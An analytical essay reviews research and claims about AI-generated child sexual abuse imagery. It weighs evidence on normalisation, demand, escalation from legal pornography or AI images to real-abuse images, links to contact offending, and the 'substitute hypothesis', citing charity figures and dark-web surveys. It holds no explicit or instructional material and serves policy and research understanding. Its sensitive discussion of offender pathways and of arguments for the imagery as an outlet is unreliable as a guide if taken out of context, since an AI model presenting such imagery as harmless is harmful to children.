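Some people who look at AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery believe it is acceptable because no child is involved. In February 2024 the BBC described several people who had contacted the Lucy Faithfull Foundation about it. One woman had discovered that her 26-year-old partner was viewing such images, which he said was not serious because they "aren't real". A teacher was worried about her 37-year-old partner, whose images seemed illegal, though neither of them was sure. A 43-year-old IT worker, whom the BBC called Neil, contacted the charity after police arrested him for making AI images. He denied being attracted to children, said he would never view images of real children and claimed he was just fascinated by the technology.

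Donald Findlater of the charity called this way of thinking "a dangerous view". One reply is that real children are often involved after all, because offenders alter their photographs or reuse images of past abuse. The charity also argues that viewing changes the viewer, which would matter even if the child in the picture did not exist. That argument contains several claims that people often run together:

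- viewing makes the sexual abuse of children seem normal;
- it creates demand for more images;
- people move from legal pornography to illegal images;
- people move from AI images to images of real abuse;
- viewing makes contact offending (abuse in person) more likely.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a man might stop thinking of abuse as serious but never abuse a child himself. The evidence for each claim also differs. Researchers have recently surveyed people directly about AI images, but the research on contact offending mostly concerns photographs and videos of real abuse. Officials and campaigners have applied its findings to AI images.

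### Normalisation and demand

The argument that viewing normalises abuse starts with how viewers excuse what they do. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people who view abuse images mostly do not think abuse is right, but tell themselves that looking does little harm. AI images make that easier to believe, and online groups of other viewers may reinforce the belief.

The BBC's cases are direct evidence that some people who view AI images think this way. They do not show that viewing caused the belief, since a man who already thinks generated images are harmless has less reason to avoid them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little evidence of a direct link between such beliefs and the risk of offending.

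Frances Frost, the charity's director of communications and advocacy, used broader wording in an Internet Watch Foundation announcement in July 2025, saying that AI imagery "normalises sexual violence towards children". This could mean that the viewer's own attitudes change, which is plausible but untested. It could also mean that society is becoming more tolerant, but the charity's 2024 survey gives no sign of that, since 88% of respondents thought the images should be illegal.

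Frost also said that the imagery generates demand for child sexual abuse images. There is good evidence of demand for the AI images themselves. Ofcom paid the Finnish charity Protect Children to survey people who had searched for abuse images on the dark web. According to Ofcom's *New research to support global efforts to tackle child sexual abuse* (2026), 29% of the 20,592 respondents had viewed AI imagery and 10% had created it. Users were also commissioning, exchanging and selling it.

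Protect Children's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026) reports that 35% of respondents had viewed or created AI imagery, and that half of these people were involved in commissioning it or producing it for profit. The published summary does not separate buyers from sellers. The percentages are also hard to reconcile. If they share the same base, about 6% of respondents said they had created AI imagery but not that they had viewed any. Perhaps some of them took "viewed" to mean images made by other people.

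Cheap generated images could in principle reduce demand for images of real abuse by taking customers away from people who sell recordings of it, but they could also increase the use of those recordings as raw material. In *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report*, a set of slides on the same survey, Soloveva reports that 64% of the respondents who viewed AI imagery viewed versions derived from existing abuse images. Somebody has to obtain the originals to make those. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report concerns that the trade in AI models fuels demand for real abuse material, but do not measure the effect. The argument from demand also hardly applies to a man who makes images on his own computer and neither buys nor shares any.

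### From legal pornography to illegal images

Staff at the Lucy Faithfull Foundation regularly work with people who began with legal pornography and went on to sexual images of children. Smith explains this partly by the Coolidge effect, in which sexual interest fades with familiarity and revives when something new appears. A person who keeps looking for novelty may end up seeking more extreme material.

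Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two routes by which AI imagery could draw people into offending. In the first, someone who has built up a tolerance to adult pornography moves on to AI images of children. Loosely moderated image generators make this step easier because they blur the boundary between the two. The second route depends on weakened inhibition. Someone with a longstanding sexual interest in children, who has held back out of conscience or fear of the law, tries AI images because they seem safe or legal. The charity's message that the images are illegal seems better suited to the second person, who starts partly because of a mistake about the law.

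Both routes are inferred from research on older kinds of material, though some people could plausibly follow each one. *Identity under threat*, a study of people who view abuse images without the police knowing, cites estimates that between 49% and 85% of viewers have a sexual interest in children, depending on the method and the group studied. Others start viewing because of compulsive sexual behaviour, curiosity or the appeal of something forbidden.

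The charity's best figure supporting the tolerance route comes from people under 25 who had sought help to stop viewing illegal images. Smith reports that almost half of them gave risky or escalating pornography use as the main reason for their behaviour. They may be right, but blaming pornography is probably easier than admitting to a sexual interest in children. Smith also acknowledges that not everyone who views adult pornography goes on to illegal images. The charity's casework cannot show how many do, because the charity mostly meets people whose behaviour has already become a problem.

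Surveys of how people first saw abuse images give the tolerance route only partial support. Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues analysed 1,546 responses from people who had searched for such images on the dark web in *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online* (2022). About 19% had first seen illegal material after looking for other hard-core pornography, while 43% had come across it by accident and 22% had gone looking for it. Nearly two-thirds were under 18 when they first saw it, so many of them had probably not spent years building up tolerance. A later survey by Napier and colleagues, which Culture Reframed summarises, also found that most viewers first discovered the material unintentionally. These results do not rule the route out, because people whose searches are already becoming more extreme can also come across the material by accident.

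A more recent study casts doubt on the idea that viewers follow a single path from mild to extreme pornography. In *Crossing the Line*, de Roos and Willkomm (2026) questioned 228 men aged 18 to 35, mostly students, about 20 types of pornography. For each type, they multiplied how often a man watched it by how little it aroused him, on the theory that desensitised people keep watching things that no longer excite them. Scores could range from 0 to 16, and no type averaged more than about 3.2. The types fell into five clusters, only one of which was consistently linked with searching for or encountering illegal images. That cluster combined sexual cartoons with other material that was uncommon in a mostly heterosexual sample, and it was not the most extreme of the five.

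This is weak evidence either way. The researchers questioned each man only once, so they could not observe whether anyone escalated. A man who watches something without much arousal may also just be curious. Only two participants said they had searched for content depicting children. The study did not measure the use of AI images, although de Roos and Willkomm suggest that cartoons might be a gateway by making a sexual interest in childlike characters seem normal.

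### From AI images to images of real abuse

In the July 2025 announcement, Frost said that 91% of people who contact the charity to say they are viewing AI images say they have also viewed sexual images of children that were not made by AI. This is direct evidence about AI imagery, and it counts against the idea that AI images fully replace other images for these people. Neil's account of himself appears to be an exception.

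The figure doesn't show which kind of image came first. Some callers may have started with AI images and moved on to photographs of real children, which is what the charity means when it calls AI images a gateway. Others may have viewed photographs for years and added AI images when they became available. The 91% would also include a man who gave up photographs and now views only AI images, because it counts anyone who has ever viewed both. To distinguish these cases, the charity would need to publish which kind callers viewed first and whether they stopped viewing either. It would also help to know how many people the percentage covers, since only 25 people had called about their own use of AI in the first months of the AI campaign.

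The figure also leaves out people who never call. People usually contact Stop It Now because they are worried or because the police have arrested them. Someone who looks only at AI images and sees nothing wrong with them has little reason to call unless the police intervene, so the charity would probably miss many of the people for whom AI images are a substitute.

Protect Children's survey has a similar bias. It recruited people while they were searching for abuse images, so it may have missed those who were satisfied with AI images they made themselves. Still, the results suggest that only a minority of respondents who viewed AI imagery kept to images of invented children. Soloveva reports that 77% of this group viewed fully generated images, but 64% viewed altered pictures of real children, so at most 36% could have kept to invented children.

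Even someone who wants to view only AI-generated images may see recordings of real children being abused. Three in five respondents to the same survey could not distinguish AI-generated imagery from other material, and the BBC noted that some images labelled as AI-made may not be.

Some reports also describe how people might move from AI images to images of real abuse. In The Critic's *Artificially Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material is not a victimless crime* (2024), the researcher Sheepshanks describes finding frequent offers to trade real abuse images in the comments beneath AI images of children, where people who came only for the AI images would see them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an IWF report that some offenders discussed giving AI images to people who had not offended, as a deliberate gateway to photographs of abuse. These observations show opportunity and intent, but not how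 many people go on to view images of real abuse.

Some respondents to the Protect Children survey also warned that AI images could lead to worse behaviour, either because the novelty wears off or because the images encourage fantasies that people may act on. Their testimony deserves some weight because they were familiar with the subject. But Soloveva does not say how many respondents said this, or whether they were describing their own experience or guessing about others.

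### From viewing to contact offending

Findlater told the BBC that deviant sexual fantasy is the strongest predictor of reoffending among people convicted of a sexual crime, and that anyone who feeds such a fantasy is more likely to harm children. The first claim covers only people with convictions, which many viewers of AI images do not have. It also does not establish that feeding the fantasy raises the risk, because people with the strongest fantasies may view more images and reoffend more often without the viewing making any difference. To show that viewing raises the risk, researchers would need evidence that the risk changes when the amount of viewing changes.

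Like Findlater, the National Crime Agency has concluded that viewing abuse images, whether real or AI-generated, "materially increases the risk" that an offender will go on to abuse a child. Its head, Graeme Biggar, said this in December 2023 while calling for tougher sentences. The agency sees intelligence and cases that outsiders do not, so its judgement carries some weight, but the BBC's report gives no data to check it against. Kerry Smith, the chief executive of the IWF, was more cautious in Ofcom's announcement of March 2026, saying only that AI imagery "may increase the risk of contact offending".

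Much of the published case rests on a survey by Insoll and colleagues, which Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite for the link between viewing and seeking contact with children. It ran on dark web search engines between May and October 2021, showing people who searched for abuse images a link to an anonymous questionnaire instead of results. Of the 108,330 people who opened the questionnaire, 4,044 completed it. The researchers kept only those who had answered all the relevant questions and said they viewed sexual images of children, which left 1,546, about one in 70 of those who had opened the questionnaire.

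When asked how often they had "sought direct contact with children through online platforms" after viewing illegal material, 42% of respondents said at least rarely, and 10% said weekly or nearly every time. In answer to a separate question, 58% said they had at some point feared that viewing might lead them to commit sexual acts against a child or another person.

How often people viewed illegal material was the best predictor of whether they sought contact:

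| How often respondents viewed illegal material | Respondents | Had sought contact with children online |
|---|---|---|
| Occasionally | 712 | 23% |
| Once a month | 239 | 58% |
| Several times a month | 253 | 57% |
| Weekly | 182 | 56% |
| Daily | 160 | 61% |

The main difference in whether people had sought contact was between occasional viewers and everyone else. People who viewed once a month were about as likely to have done so as people who viewed weekly, whereas weekly viewers would be expected to be more likely if each extra viewing added to the risk. But daily viewers sought contact more often than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for other factors. How long people had been viewing mattered much less. After adjustment, only those who had been viewing for five years or more differed from the newest viewers, and only slightly.

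The survey measured online contact, not abuse in person. It did not ask why people sought contact or whether they had done so before they first viewed illegal images. Someone with a strong sexual interest in children might both view images and seek contact more often, which would produce the same pattern even if viewing had no effect. Respondents volunteered, and nobody could check their answers. Insoll and colleagues suspect that some people concealed what they had done, so the true share could be higher, although they also mention that some confessions may be false.

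Insoll and colleagues cite earlier estimates that between 1% and 85% of image offenders have also committed contact offences. A 2011 meta-analysis of many such studies found that 12% of image offenders had an official record of a contact offence against a child, while 55% admitted to one when researchers asked them, which suggests that official records miss a lot of abuse. Both percentages describe past offences, and some offenders start viewing images only after they have abused a child, so the figures do not establish that one kind of offending causes the other. They do show that the two often occur together, which is a good reason for the police to take image offenders seriously.

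None of this research measured the effect of AI images, and the 2021 survey closed before today's image generators were widely available. Whether the results apply to AI images depends on why viewing is linked to further offending. A realistic AI image should have much the same effect as a photograph if sexual arousal to pictures of children raises the risk. But if the risk comes mainly from mixing with other offenders, it may not apply to someone who makes images alone. The survey gives some support to this second explanation, since people in touch with other viewers were more likely to have sought contact with children, but it can't show which explanation is right.

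### The argument that AI images could prevent abuse

Sheepshanks calls the opposing view the "substitute hypothesis". Its best-known academic version comes from the philosophers Moen and Sterri, who considered computer-generated images, fictional depictions and child sex robots. As Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe it, the pair argued that such material might prevent abuse by giving some people an outlet that involves no real child. The argument has some force, because people who are sexually attracted to children have no acceptable way to act on that attraction with anyone, and if pictures of invented children kept even a few of them from abusing a real child, the benefit would be very large.

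Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Diamond and others on pornography and sex crimes in the Czech Republic as an example of research suggesting that sexual offences, including child abuse, may fall when pornography becomes easier to obtain. They respond that this was a natural experiment, in which the researchers did not control the conditions they compared. Other changes in the country over the same period, such as in policing or people's willingness to report abuse, could have affected the figures. National rates also cannot show whether the people who used the material stopped offending. The pornography included images of real abuse, so the study did not test the effect of images that involve no child.

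Ó Ciardha and colleagues also reject the comparison with harm reduction for drug users. A clinic can supply a drug in measured doses under supervision, but people use AI imagery in private, in any quantity, and can make it as extreme as they like. According to an IWF analyst in Police Professional's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, offenders on the dark web welcome each advance in AI because it makes scenes more realistic or more severe. Sheepshanks found that users of AI images treated them as an addition to photographs of abuse, not a replacement.

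These replies count strongly against the claim that freely available AI imagery is a safe outlet, but less strongly against the claim that it helps some people. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 viewers, AI images kept 20 from abusing a child and led another 30 to do so. The images would do more harm than good, even though they had stopped 20 people. If the numbers were reversed, the images would prevent more abuse than they caused, but a survey of people who were still searching for illegal material might produce much the same results. No study described here estimates either number.

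Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe the claim that AI imagery is harmless as extraordinary, and say it needs extraordinary evidence. That is a reasonable standard for a proposal to make the images available, because a mistake could lead to the abuse of children. But a lack of evidence that the images prevent offending doesn't prove that they lead to it. In most places the paper says that AI imagery "may" lead people into offending, but its conclusion calls the imagery "an active facilitator of harm". That description is easier to defend for blackmail and altered photographs than for the effect of private viewing.

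Ó Ciardha and colleagues do leave room for research into carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery, which they suggest might help some people live without offending. The material could not depict real children or be built from images of them, and the research would have to comply with the law and meet strict standards of evidence. They do not assume that the material would be sexual, since what helps might have more to do with a need for relationships. A sexual version would be hard to test in the UK, where making a realistic indecent image of an invented child is already a crime.
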